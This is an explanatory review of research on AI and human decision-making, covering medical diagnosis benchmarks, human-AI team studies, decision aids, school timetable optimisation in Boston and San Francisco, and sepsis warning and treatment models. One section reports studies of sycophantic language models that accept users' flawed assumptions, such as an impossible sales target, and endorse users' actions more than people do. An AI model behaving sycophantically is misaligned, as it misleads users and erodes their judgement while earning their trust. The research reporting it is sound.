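The researchers used 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and a second set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, found the expected diagnosis in the difficult cases 83% of the time, while physicians found it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% of the time without them. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

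The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would normally refer a very unusual case to specialists. The emergency cases are the fairer comparison for this reason, and the gap in those cases is still large. Simulated patients are also easier to question than real ones, who may forget a symptom or describe it badly. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments.

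### Diagnosis and treatment as different kinds of problem

Sokol and colleagues doubt that a model should handle semi-structured clinical tasks from start to finish. MAI-DxO handled diagnosis from start to finish and did better than the physicians. This does not contradict the paper's general argument, because each benchmark case had one accepted diagnosis. Finding it was a structured problem by the newer definition, although no doctor had a procedure that reliably led to the answer. The result does count against treating all medical reasoning as semi-structured.

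Not every diagnosis is like this. Journals tend to publish a puzzling case once somebody has solved it, while a family doctor may never learn what caused a patient's stomach ache. Some diagnoses also depend on a convention, such as how many symptoms a person must have, and for how long, to be diagnosed with depression.

Even within the benchmark, choosing tests involved a trade-off between accuracy and cost. A version of MAI-DxO designed to save money was right in 81% of the difficult cases instead of 83%, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. The benchmark can measure accuracy and cost, but it cannot determine how much a hospital should pay for two more correct diagnoses per hundred cases.

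The choice of treatment depends more directly on the patient's preferences than diagnosis does. In a trial reported in 2023, Freddie Hamdy and colleagues randomly assigned 1,643 British men with early prostate cancer to surgery, radiotherapy or regular monitoring. After 15 years, about 3% of the men had died of the disease, with no clear difference between the groups. The cancer had spread in about 9% of the men who started with monitoring and 5% of those who started with surgery. But in yearly surveys between 7 and 12 years after treatment began, 18% to 24% of the surgery group used pads for leaking urine, compared with 9% to 11% of the monitoring group. Two men with the same diagnosis and the same facts could reasonably choose differently. The MAI-DxO study did not measure the quality of treatment or what happened to patients, so it is evidence about diagnosis but not about the choice of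 treatment.

### People who decide with an AI's advice

MAI-DxO worked without a doctor, but for several years researchers had mostly studied people who receive a suggestion from an AI system and then make the final choice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together, which produced 370 comparisons. The table gives the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A positive number means the combination did better.

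| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| … in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| … in creation tasks | +0.19 |
| … when people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| … when the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People did better with AI advice than without it, but on average the results would have been better still if either the people or the AI, whichever performed better alone, had done the whole task. Decision tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and creation tasks involved open-ended work such as writing a text or making an image. The gain from combining people and AI in creation tasks rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably is not.

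Combinations of people and AI did worst in tasks with a fixed list of options, where researchers could usually check the answer, and better in open-ended work. This fits poorly with the rule that a machine should recommend only where there is one best answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains a lot of routine filling in, which people can leave to the AI while they supply the idea. But in most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

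Simple arithmetic shows when that choice goes wrong. Suppose that the AI alone is right in a cases out of 100, and that people correct c of its mistakes but replace s of its right answers with wrong ones. Together they are right in

a + c − s

cases. In one experiment, the AI recognised fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, so people spoiled four more right answers per hundred than they corrected mistakes. A review is either genuine or fake, which means that overruling the AI helps only if the person is right more than half the times they do it. The same researchers also had people identify birds, again with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 mistakes.

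The experiments are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. AI has become better than people at many more tasks since 2023, so the situation in the last row of the table is now more common. Two trials with doctors, both using the 2023 model GPT-4, show that the pattern also depends on the task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. Doctors who could consult the model scored 76%, hardly more than the 74% scored by doctors who could not. The model alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In 2025 the team published a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients, for example what to do about an unexpected finding on a scan. Doctors with the model scored 6.5 points higher than doctors without it, and about as high as the model alone. Experts wrote the scoring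 guide for those cases, so the scores measure how closely the doctors' plans matched what the experts looked for.

### Learning when to trust the advice

People can judge when to overrule an AI only if they have some way to learn how reliable it is. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that participants in most of them had little chance to learn. Participants typically did about 30 tasks in a single session, with no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

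Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its suggestions. Compared with the better of people or AI alone, human-AI combinations scored −0.31 with explanations but no feedback, and +0.30 with both. This may be because an explanation can sound convincing even when the suggestion is wrong, so people need to see some results before they can tell which explanations to believe. In three studies with data on individual tasks, people gradually came to follow a more accurate AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

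The estimate for feedback with explanations rests on only 24 comparisons, and its plausible range is −0.18 to +0.48. None of the studies experimentally varied whether participants received feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. Berger and colleagues therefore call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Feedback also requires a right answer that people learn soon enough. A radiologist can find out whether a shadow on an X-ray was a tumour, but a patient who chose monitoring over surgery never finds out how life would have gone after surgery. Even a good result would not show that the choice suited them.

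### Advice to consultants and entrepreneurs

Management decisions have fewer clear answers than medical diagnoses, but researchers can design an exercise that has a clear answer. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues did this in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), a study of 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. The study also included open-ended tasks, such as inventing and marketing a new shoe. Consultants with GPT-4 finished about 12% more of these open-ended tasks, worked 25% faster, and received quality ratings about 40% higher.

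The other task was to recommend which of a company's brands deserved investment. The researchers had planted the right answer in a spreadsheet and some interview notes in a way that GPT-4 was likely to miss. About 84% of the consultants who worked without GPT-4 found the right brand, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. Yet graders rated the recommendations of consultants who had used GPT-4 more highly for quality, even when they named the wrong brand. Newer models are far better at such analysis, so performance on this task is weak evidence of what AI can do today. The ratings are more worrying, because most real business decisions have no known right answer to check against, and a manager may have only a well-written recommendation to judge by.

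In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues measured the effect of AI advice on business results. They gave some of 640 small business owners in Kenya a GPT-4-based assistant on WhatsApp and gave the others a standard business guide. Over five months, the assistant had no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well beforehand gained about 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly lost about 8%.

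An early version of the paper attributed this gap to the weaker owners asking for help with harder problems. The later version finds that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. If that is right, the assistant left owners with the hardest part of the decision, which was working out whether, for example, a price cut, longer opening hours or a new supplier would suit their shop best. But the researchers found this explanation by searching through the conversations afterwards, so it needs a separate test.

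### Vague instructions and sycophancy

Managers often ask for advice without making their aim clear. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, studied this with 30 business scenarios and four language models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They put three kinds of ambiguity into every task. One task asked for a "highly effective" plan to review "all new and under-performing channels". It did not define effectiveness, and the second phrase could mean only the channels that were both new and underperforming, or every channel that was either.

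The models first had to find the ambiguities and ask questions about them. A person answered the questions, and the models then made a decision based on the clarified task. An automated system, which the researchers had checked against human judgement, rated the decisions on qualities such as how practical they were, how well the model justified them and whether they met the stated constraints. Clarification improved the advice for strategic, tactical and operational decisions, and the largest gain was in meeting constraints.

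Part of that improvement is almost inevitable, because a model can follow a limit more easily once somebody has stated it. The improvement also fits Simon's view that much of the work lies in preparing a problem for the solver. By specifying what "highly effective" meant, the person supplied the criterion that the model lacked. The ratings cannot show whether it was a good criterion for the firm. In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) use two manufacturing cases to argue that AI can search more options than people can but has trouble acting without a measurable goal. They add that a clear goal is not always enough to justify handing a decision over to AI. They would let AI inspect car paint on its own, but expect people to stay involved in choosing a factory site, where mistakes are expensive and hard to undo.

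Ozturk Birim and colleagues also gave the models flawed instructions to test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. For example, if a manager sets a mathematically impossible sales target, a sycophantic model writes a plan to reach it. Some models challenged the flawed assumptions, while others accepted them. The researchers attribute sycophancy to training in which people rate a model's answers, because raters tend to prefer answers that confirm their beliefs.

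How much a model should agree depends on what the user has said. It is a mistake for a model to accept a manager's false arithmetic, but accepting the manager's wish to grow slowly and avoid debt respects a preference, and a model that planned for fast growth instead would be overstepping. People often state a preference and a factual claim together. "We have to cut prices to survive" contains an aim, which is the manager's to set, and a forecast, which may be wrong. A 2023 study by Leonardo Ranaldi and Giulia Pucci, cited by Ozturk Birim and colleagues, found that models deferred to users more readily on matters of opinion, where it is harder to show that agreement was a mistake, than on questions with a definite answer.

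In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with about 1,600 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants who received sycophantic answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and trusted the model more. A company that adjusts its assistant based on whether users liked the advice could therefore make the advice worse.

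### Aids that show trade-offs without recommending

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website for people who face a choice about treatment or screening. It describes the options and the chances of each outcome, and helps people think about which outcomes matter most to them. It does not name a best option. An aid for early prostate cancer might show how many out of 100 men can expect the cancer to spread and how many can expect to leak urine under each treatment.

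Dawn Stacey and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the medical research network Cochrane in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). They found 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants, covering 71 different decisions. Compared with usual care, the aids had these effects:

- People were 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that was informed and matched their values. Only 21 studies measured this, and the reviewers had moderate confidence in the result.
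- Scores on tests of knowledge rose by about 12 points out of 100.
- People were almost twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks.
- People were 28% less likely to leave the decision entirely to the clinician.
- People felt better informed and clearer about what mattered to them, but regretted their decisions about as much as other people did.

The aids cost little time. When clinicians used them during a consultation, it lasted about a minute and a half longer.

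The first result depends on how researchers decide whether a choice matches someone's values. Many studies of screening use a measure that Theresa Marteau and colleagues published in 2001. It combines a knowledge test, a questionnaire on the person's attitude to screening, and whether the person then has the screening. A choice counts as informed if the person has good knowledge and either has a positive attitude and accepts screening or has a negative attitude and declines it.

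In a German trial of information about bowel cancer screening, Anke Steckelberg and colleagues (2011) found that 44% of people who received a detailed brochure made an informed choice, compared with 13% of those who received a standard leaflet. This improvement reflected a large increase in knowledge. The share who had been screened or planned to be was almost the same in both groups, at about 72% with the brochure and 73% with the leaflet.

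In an Australian trial by Sian Smith and colleagues (2010) among adults with little formal education, a decision aid raised the share of informed choices from 12% to 34% but lowered screening from 75% to 59%. A health service would therefore consider the aid a success only if it judged it by informed choice rather than turnout.

The Cochrane review compares aids mostly with usual care, which may be a short conversation or a general leaflet. It shows that people benefit from a clear account of their options, but not that such an account works better than a recommendation. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina, comes closer to testing this, with three experiments about nutrition. When people received a recommendation with an explanation, they made better choices than without help but learned nothing they could use later. The result was the same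 when they chose first and saw the AI's advice afterwards. When they saw only the explanation and had to reach their own conclusion, they chose more accurately and also learned. This suggests that withholding the recommendation need not make decisions less accurate. However, the questions had right answers, such as which meal contained more of a nutrient, so the study does not show how a recommendation affects people whose choice depends on what they value.

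### How researchers score decisions without a right answer

In these experiments, researchers judged decisions by expert ratings, later results or fit with the person's values. Ratings are quick and can cover almost any kind of decision. However, the study of consultants shows that graders can reward a bad choice that is presented well. Experts may also share a mistaken view of their field and so give a low score to an unusual but better plan. Using AI as the rater does not avoid this problem. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (2025), Anil Doshi and colleagues had language models compare business plans. Single evaluations were often inconsistent, but the combined ranking from many evaluations resembled that of human experts. Combining evaluations makes the ranking more stable, but it would not remove any errors that the models share with the experts.

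Later results depend less on opinion, but luck affects them. Suppose good advice raises a new business's chance of surviving from 50% to 60%. Four in ten businesses with good advice would still fail, and a trial would need about 390 businesses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An owner can learn very little from how a single decision turned out. Researchers also have to choose which results to count. The Kenyan study measured revenue and profit, so an owner who used the assistant's advice to earn the same amount in fewer hours would show no gain.

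Fit with a person's values is the only one of these measures that lets two people choose differently from the same facts and both be right. But the result depends on how researchers measure values. People may adjust what they say matters to them after they have chosen, so a questionnaire at the end of a study can overstate the fit. An aid can also influence people's values, for example by describing incontinence at length and the worry of living with an untreated cancer in one line. Tversky and his colleagues found that people weigh lives against money differently depending on the form of the question, and the same could happen with risks and side effects.

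The measure also requires a single person whose values count. If the three siblings used a decision aid, all of them could score as having made an informed choice and still disagree about where their father should live.

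## Deployed systems for school timetables and sepsis care

A school timetable has to suit tens of thousands of families, because the district cannot set a different one for each family. Boston and San Francisco both used optimisation to try to improve their timetables, with help from some of the same researchers, but only San Francisco put its new timetable into use. Hospitals use algorithms for a different kind of decision, how to treat patients with sepsis. Nearly everyone wants the patient to survive, but doctors often disagree about what will help.

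### Bus routes in Boston

Boston's school district launched a national competition in the winter of 2016 for a better way to plan its bus routes. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. Until then, staff had worked out the routes by hand for 125 public schools and more than 80 private and charter schools. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe how their program does it:

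1. It assigns students to stops within walking distance, using as few stops as possible.
2. It links each school's stops into bus trips. It prepares several sets of trips per school, some with fewer buses and others with shorter rides.
3. It picks one set for each school so that as many buses as possible can go on to serve another school.
4. It combines the trips into a schedule for each bus.

The third step matters because the best routes for one school may be bad for the city as a whole. In tests, preparing two sets of trips for each school and choosing between them based on what suited the whole system improved the results by 20%.

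The program's routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the staff's routes. To keep the change manageable, the district removed only 50 buses in the first year, which saved about $5 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

Bus routing has more than one criterion, since fewer buses can mean longer rides. But Boston could cut buses without lengthening the average ride, so it did not have to decide how much longer children should ride to save a bus. According to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019), the district ran the program each summer to produce a master schedule, which staff then adjusted by hand during the year.

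### The model for Boston's start times

Start times affect the cost of buses because one bus can serve several schools if they open at different times. Suppose two neighbouring schools need five buses each. The district needs ten buses if both schools start at 8:30, but five may be enough if one starts at 7:30.

Boston set three school start times in 1990 (7:30, 8:30 and 9:30) and planned to rotate schools among them every five years, but the rotation never happened. By 2017, 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although research links early starts to poor health and lower achievement in teenagers. Elementary schools tended to start later in wealthier neighbourhoods.

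With three possible times for each of 125 schools, there are 3¹²⁵ timetables, or about 4 × 10⁵⁹. Bertsimas and his colleagues gave each timetable a cost of the form

Σ c(S, t) + Σ c(S, t, S′, t′).

The first sum runs over all schools and measures how undesirable time t is for school S, for example because teenagers would start too early. The second runs over all pairs of schools and measures how badly their times fit together, for example because no bus could serve both. Each of the district's aims has its own set of penalties, and the model minimises a weighted average of them.

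The program starts from any timetable and picks a few schools at random. It finds the best times for those schools while the others stay fixed, then repeats this with other schools until it finds no more improvements. If it adjusts n schools at a time, any timetable better than the final one would have to change at least n + 1 schools at once. The result is therefore hard to improve, but nobody has proved that it is the best.

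The weights had to come from the district. A survey had shown that families and staff tended to favour starts between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely, even within single schools. Raising overall satisfaction by one point could take dozens of extra buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. The district therefore looked for broader values on which people agreed. A consultation that began in 2016 suggested four aims, which the district wanted to pursue fairly:

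- Have as many high school students as possible start after 8:00.
- Have as few elementary students as possible finish after 4:00.
- Give priority to schools with many students who have special needs.
- Spend the savings on buses in classrooms.

The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district chose a scenario labelled "Optimal". This scenario would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* puts the further savings at $12 million a year and reports that 85% of schools would have had new start times, with a median change of one hour.

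None of the four aims limited how far a school's hours could move or how early young children could start. A school day that runs from 9:30 to 4:10 would end at 1:55 if it began at 7:15. This is an improvement under the second aim because the children finish before 4:00, even though many of their parents would still be at work for hours.

### Why Boston withdrew the plan

The Boston School Committee approved the policy unanimously on 6 December 2017, and the district announced the new times the next day. Some elementary schools would move from 9:30 to 7:15. The law professor Ellen Goodman describes the reaction in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review). Parents complained about lost sleep and the cost of afternoon care, and some with children at different schools faced three bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition. Protesters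 at a committee meeting carried signs that read "Families over algorithms".

Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the plan on 22 December. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, Chang still argued that the schedule would have served its academic purpose, but accepted that it disrupted family life more than the district had intended. The teachers' union welcomed the decision, but said it was bad news for families who wanted later high school starts and for schools that still finished after 4:10.

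Some of the dispute was about what fairness means. Before the plan, white students were the group most likely to start between 8:00 and 9:00, at 39%. Under the plan, about 54% of students in every major racial group would have done so. The Boston branch of the NAACP (a civil rights organisation) and two other groups opposed the plan in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*. They supported later starts for high schools, but calculated that more than two thirds of Black and Latino elementary students would start before 8:00 or after 9:00. They also pointed out that parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs with fixed hours. Both figures can be right, because the district counted students of all ages and the critics counted only elementary students. A routing model cannot determine whether equal start times are fair when some families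 can adapt to them more easily than others.

This evidence suggests that the district treated a conflict of values as an optimisation problem. *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, by Joi Ito, puts more of the blame on poor communication. Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, had co-signed a newspaper article criticising the city's political process, but changed his mind after meeting the researchers. They showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of whom were white, although about 15% of the district's students are white. Ito came to believe that most people would have preferred the new timetable if they had understood its aims. However, he heard this case from the people who built the model, and the photograph does not show that civil rights groups also objected.

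The consultation had serious gaps. It reached about 10,000 people and included 17 public meetings, but according to Goodman it did not make clear how the new times would change students' days, and families had no chance to try the model. The Boston Teachers Union's *BPS Start Time Process Showed Little Respect for Parents, Students* adds that nobody asked parents whether they would accept earlier starts for elementary schools. The *Boston Globe* published a simulation that let readers vary the priorities and see the effects, but only after the protests.

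Boston never tested whether poor communication was the main problem by explaining the same plan better, but a parent who finishes work at five could understand the plan and still oppose a school day that ends at 1:55. Better consultation would probably have helped mainly by changing the plan. Families who saw draft times for their own school would have told the district that disruption mattered to them, and the researchers could have added reducing it as a fifth aim. Ito reports that the researchers could also have ruled out extremely early finishes. Either change would have meant giving up something else. Goodman notes that a more stable timetable would have been less equal, so people would still have had to decide how much equality to give up for stability.

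### San Francisco's new schedules

In December 2020, San Francisco's school district asked Arthur Delarue, who had worked on Boston's school timetable, for help with its own. A California law required middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30, and the district's schools had as many as 18 different start times. Delarue worked with Sébastien Martin, another member of the Boston team, and Zhen Lian. They describe the project in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*.

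The researchers replaced Boston's detailed estimate of bus costs with a much simpler one. According to a report by UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, this cut the time needed to produce a schedule from thirty minutes to tens of seconds. They then generated a few thousand schedules with low bus costs and put them in a Google spreadsheet. Officials could tick a box to impose a condition, see the best schedules that met it, and change the condition if they disliked the results. They could compare the schedules by transport cost, community preferences and disruption to existing routines, which Boston's list of aims had left out. This interactive search works because many different schedules cost almost the same. Delarue wanted schedules that were "good enough" on bus costs, so that officials could choose among them for other reasons.

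The district chose its start times by April 2021 and introduced them that August at all 133 schools. Each school starts at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. Many neighbouring elementary schools also finish at the same time, so their teachers can train together. The district saves more than $5 million a year on buses.

The researchers judged the project by whether the district adopted a schedule, how much money it saved, and what families and staff thought a year later. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports majority approval in a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff. A student analysis, Georgia Tech's *Surprise?* (2023), covers 6,304 responses. The 28,000 figure may be the number of people invited, since response rates at most schools were between 10% and almost 50%.

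On a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), the average was 3.26, slightly above neutral. It depended heavily on which of the three times a family had wanted:

| Time the school received | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Parent's first choice | 4.09 |
| Parent's second choice | 2.73 |
| Parent's third choice | 1.84 |

If these averages cover the same people as the overall figure, between about 39% and 63% of them got their first choice. Parents who did not were, on average, dissatisfied. Average satisfaction also differed by race, ranging from 2.90 among American Indian and Alaskan Native respondents to 3.68 among Pacific Islanders, with African Americans at 2.98 and Asians at 3.41. San Francisco therefore found a timetable that enough people would accept, although it did not suit everyone.

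The survey also cannot show whether people preferred the new times to the old ones, because there was no matching survey from before the change. It covered elementary schools and schools that combine elementary and middle grades, but not high schools. The district planned to use the answers to decide whether to change the times again from the 2024–25 school year (SFUSD, 2022).

### Drawing causes from two cases

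Delarue and his colleagues think that San Francisco succeeded partly because officials could explore the options themselves. Comparing San Francisco in 2021 with Boston in 2017 cannot confirm this, because the cities differed in many other ways. California had already passed a law requiring high schools to start later, so San Francisco's officials did not have to defend that aim against competing ones. The city's students were also learning online when the district chose its times, so families had fewer daily routines to protect.

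Goodman criticises Boston for publishing its times only nine months before they would take effect. San Francisco gave even less notice, announcing its schedules on 25 May for schools that would reopen on 16 August (SFUSD, 2021). So short notice alone does not always defeat a new timetable, although it may have mattered more in Boston, where families already had settled routines.

The events in Boston make it very likely that the size of the changes caused the withdrawal. The committee approved the general aims with no votes against, families protested once they saw the times for their own schools, and Chang gave disruption as the reason for withdrawing. This evidence doesn't show how many families would have accepted smaller changes. Similarly, a single success shows that a district can use optimisation to change its timetable, but not how often other districts would succeed.

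Simulations allow more control than deployed systems. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) used a simplified version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools and three start times, which gives 3¹⁰ or 59,049 possible timetables. One language model played a stakeholder, such as a school principal, with a hidden formula for scoring timetables. Another asked questions, ran an optimisation program and proposed timetables. In nearly 3,500 conversations, the two models found the highest-scoring timetable 65% of the time. With only one exchange, they found it 17% of the time, even if the simulated stakeholder tried to say everything relevant at once.

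The result supports the idea that people need to see proposals before they can explain what they want. But each simulated stakeholder had fixed preferences and decided alone, which makes the task easier than what either city faced. A hundred principals could each find their favourite timetable this way and still disagree about which one the district should adopt. In San Francisco, officials with the authority to decide used the spreadsheet to choose, and most parents learned of the decision afterwards.

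### Why doctors disagree about sepsis

Sepsis develops when the body injures itself in response to an infection. Sokol and colleagues, whose case study is sepsis in children, cite an estimate that sepsis kills more than ten million people a year.

Doctors disagree about how to define sepsis. Under the current international criteria for children, a child has sepsis if doctors suspect or have confirmed an infection and the child scores at least two points for failure of the lungs, heart and circulation, blood clotting or nervous system. In practice, an infection counts as suspected once a doctor has ordered a test for microbes. Doctors order these tests too often, so the definition probably labels some children as septic who are not, and they then receive antibiotics they do not need. The definition may also recognise other cases too late because it requires organ failure, which Sokol and colleagues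 compare to diagnosing cancer only once it has spread. Some patients seem to have sepsis despite negative tests, and there is no generally accepted definition for these cases.

When the definition of sepsis depends partly on whether a doctor ordered a test, a program can look accurate by detecting that the doctor already suspects sepsis. In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues examined this problem in a widely used warning model from the software company Epic, using data from about 77,000 hospital stays in Michigan. They measured how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it, which would happen half the time by chance. The figure was 87% with scores from the whole stay, 62% with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% with only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

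The right treatment is also uncertain. Patients with dangerously low blood pressure usually receive fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but doctors differ on how much of each to give. The CLOVERS trial, published in 2023, randomly assigned 1,563 patients in the United States to either less fluid with earlier vasopressors or more fluid. About 14% of the first group and 15% of the second died within 90 days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One approach may still be better for particular patients, but doctors can't identify those patients from the averages.

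Better evidence could settle much of the disagreement over sepsis, because most doctors would adopt whatever treatment proved to save more lives. Parents in Boston, by contrast, could agree on every consequence of the timetable and still rank it differently. Values still matter in some sepsis cases, for example when a very ill patient would refuse months of intensive care, or when doctors weigh the benefit of early antibiotics for one person against the bacterial resistance that overuse causes.

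### Systems that warn about sepsis

A warning system estimates which patients have or will soon develop sepsis and alerts the staff, who decide what to do. The estimate is mainly a forecast, so researchers can compare it with what happens, subject to the problems with defining sepsis. As with parole decisions, someone has to choose the level of risk that triggers an alert. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues reported that an earlier version of Epic's model raised an alert in 18% of 38,455 hospital stays but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and that only about one in eight alerted patients had it.

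The best-known favourable results come from TREWS, a warning system that researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed and introduced at five hospitals. When it raises an alert, a doctor or another senior clinician reviews the patient and confirms or dismisses the suspicion of sepsis. In 2022, Katharine Henry and colleagues reported that TREWS had detected 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases. Clinicians reviewed 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they reviewed.

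Roy Adams and colleagues then examined deaths in a prospective study of the same hospitals. TREWS monitored about 590,000 patients, of whom 6,877 had sepsis and triggered an alert before anyone had started antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, a relative reduction of about 19%.

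Both groups had TREWS, so the study compared fast responses with slow ones rather than hospitals with and without the system. Clinicians may confirm an alert quickly because the signs are clear or because the ward has enough staff, and either could improve survival. Adams and his colleagues adjusted for many patient characteristics but could not adjust for factors missing from the records. The result fits the claim that quick action on an alert saves lives, but it does not show how many patients in the fast group would have received quick care without TREWS.

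Studies with other designs also favour warnings. In 2024, Aaron Boussina and colleagues reported that deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a system called COMPOSER. Other improvements made at the same time could have contributed. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues avoided this problem in a trial in Saudi Arabia by randomising the order in which 45 hospital wards switched on their alerts. Among some 60,000 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower with alerts.

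The Saudi system raised an alert if a patient met at least two of three conditions: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. It used no machine learning. The most rigorous of these studies tested the simplest rule. As in the comparisons of formulas with experts, a crude score can be useful if it makes people act consistently. The trial does not show whether a more complex model would have saved more patients, because no ward used one.

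### Systems that recommend treatment

A program that recommends treatment has to predict what would happen under each option, although every past patient received only one. The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It sorts patients into 750 states according to their vital signs and test results. Every four hours it chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It learned the value of giving treatment a to a patient in state s from hospital records, using the rule

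Q(s, a) = 0.99 × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′).

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the patient is in state s′ four hours later, and V(s′) is the value of that state if the patient gets the best treatment from then on. Surviving for 90 days is worth 100 points and dying is worth −100. If we ignore the factor of 0.99, which makes later results count slightly less, a value of 40 means a 70% chance of survival. The program recommends the treatment with the highest value.

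Komorowski and his colleagues turned treatment into a structured problem by choosing survival as the objective. Few people would object to that choice, though it ignores how disabled the survivors are. The weak point is the estimate of each treatment's effect. Doctors give high doses of vasopressors to the sickest patients, so high doses will look harmful unless the 750 states capture how sick each patient is. Sokol and colleagues describe a related problem. A recovering patient who is ready to go home can have the same measurements at a given moment as a deteriorating patient who is about to need intensive care. A program that uses only those measurements will treat them alike.

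Old records are also a poor test of a new policy. Three days of treatment contain 18 four-hour steps. If doctors chose the recommended option half the time, independently at each step, only one patient in 2¹⁸, or 262,144, would have received the recommended treatment at every step. Statistical methods can give more weight to patients whose treatment came close, but then the result may depend on a handful of people. In the AI Clinician study, deaths were lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations. This is encouraging, but doses may match the recommendations more often in patients who are easy to treat.

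In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Venkatesh Sivaraman and colleagues studied how clinicians would use such advice. They built a display of recommendations from a model like the AI Clinician, and 24 intensive care clinicians used it to make decisions about real past cases. Explanations generally made the clinicians more confident in the system. Some ignored the advice and others trusted it, but clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed another, which the researchers call negotiation. For example, a clinician might accept the advice on vasopressors but wait before giving more fluid.

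Even though the program named a best option, these clinicians often used its recommendation as material for their own plan, which bears on the worry that a single recommendation stops people from thinking a decision through. But they were reviewing past cases for a study, not treating a deteriorating patient, and might defer more to the program or pay less attention to it during a busy night shift. The study also did not measure whether the negotiated treatments were better than the clinicians' own or the program's. Past cases could not have shown this, because nobody knows how those patients would have fared under a different plan.

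A 2025 study by Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues addressed the narrower decision of when to add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients already receiving the usual vasopressor, norepinephrine. They derived a rule from the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested it on data that included 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. Under the rule, 87% of patients would have received vasopressin, compared with the 31% who received it from their doctors, and they would have started it earlier and while on lower doses of norepinephrine. After adjustment, patients whose actual treatment resembled the rule had about 19% lower odds of dying in hospital.

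A decision about one drug is easier to learn from records than a choice among 25 combinations every four hours, and a result that holds across many hospitals is unlikely to reflect the habits of one. But doctors had decided who got vasopressin and when, so hidden differences between patients could explain the result. In VASST, a randomised trial of 778 patients published in 2008, 35% of those who received vasopressin and 39% of those who received only norepinephrine died within 28 days, a difference that could have been due to chance. Unlike the new rule, the trial did not tailor the timing of vasopressin to each patient. To find out whether the rule saves lives, researchers would have to randomly assign some patients to treatment by the rule and others to their doctors' usual judgement.

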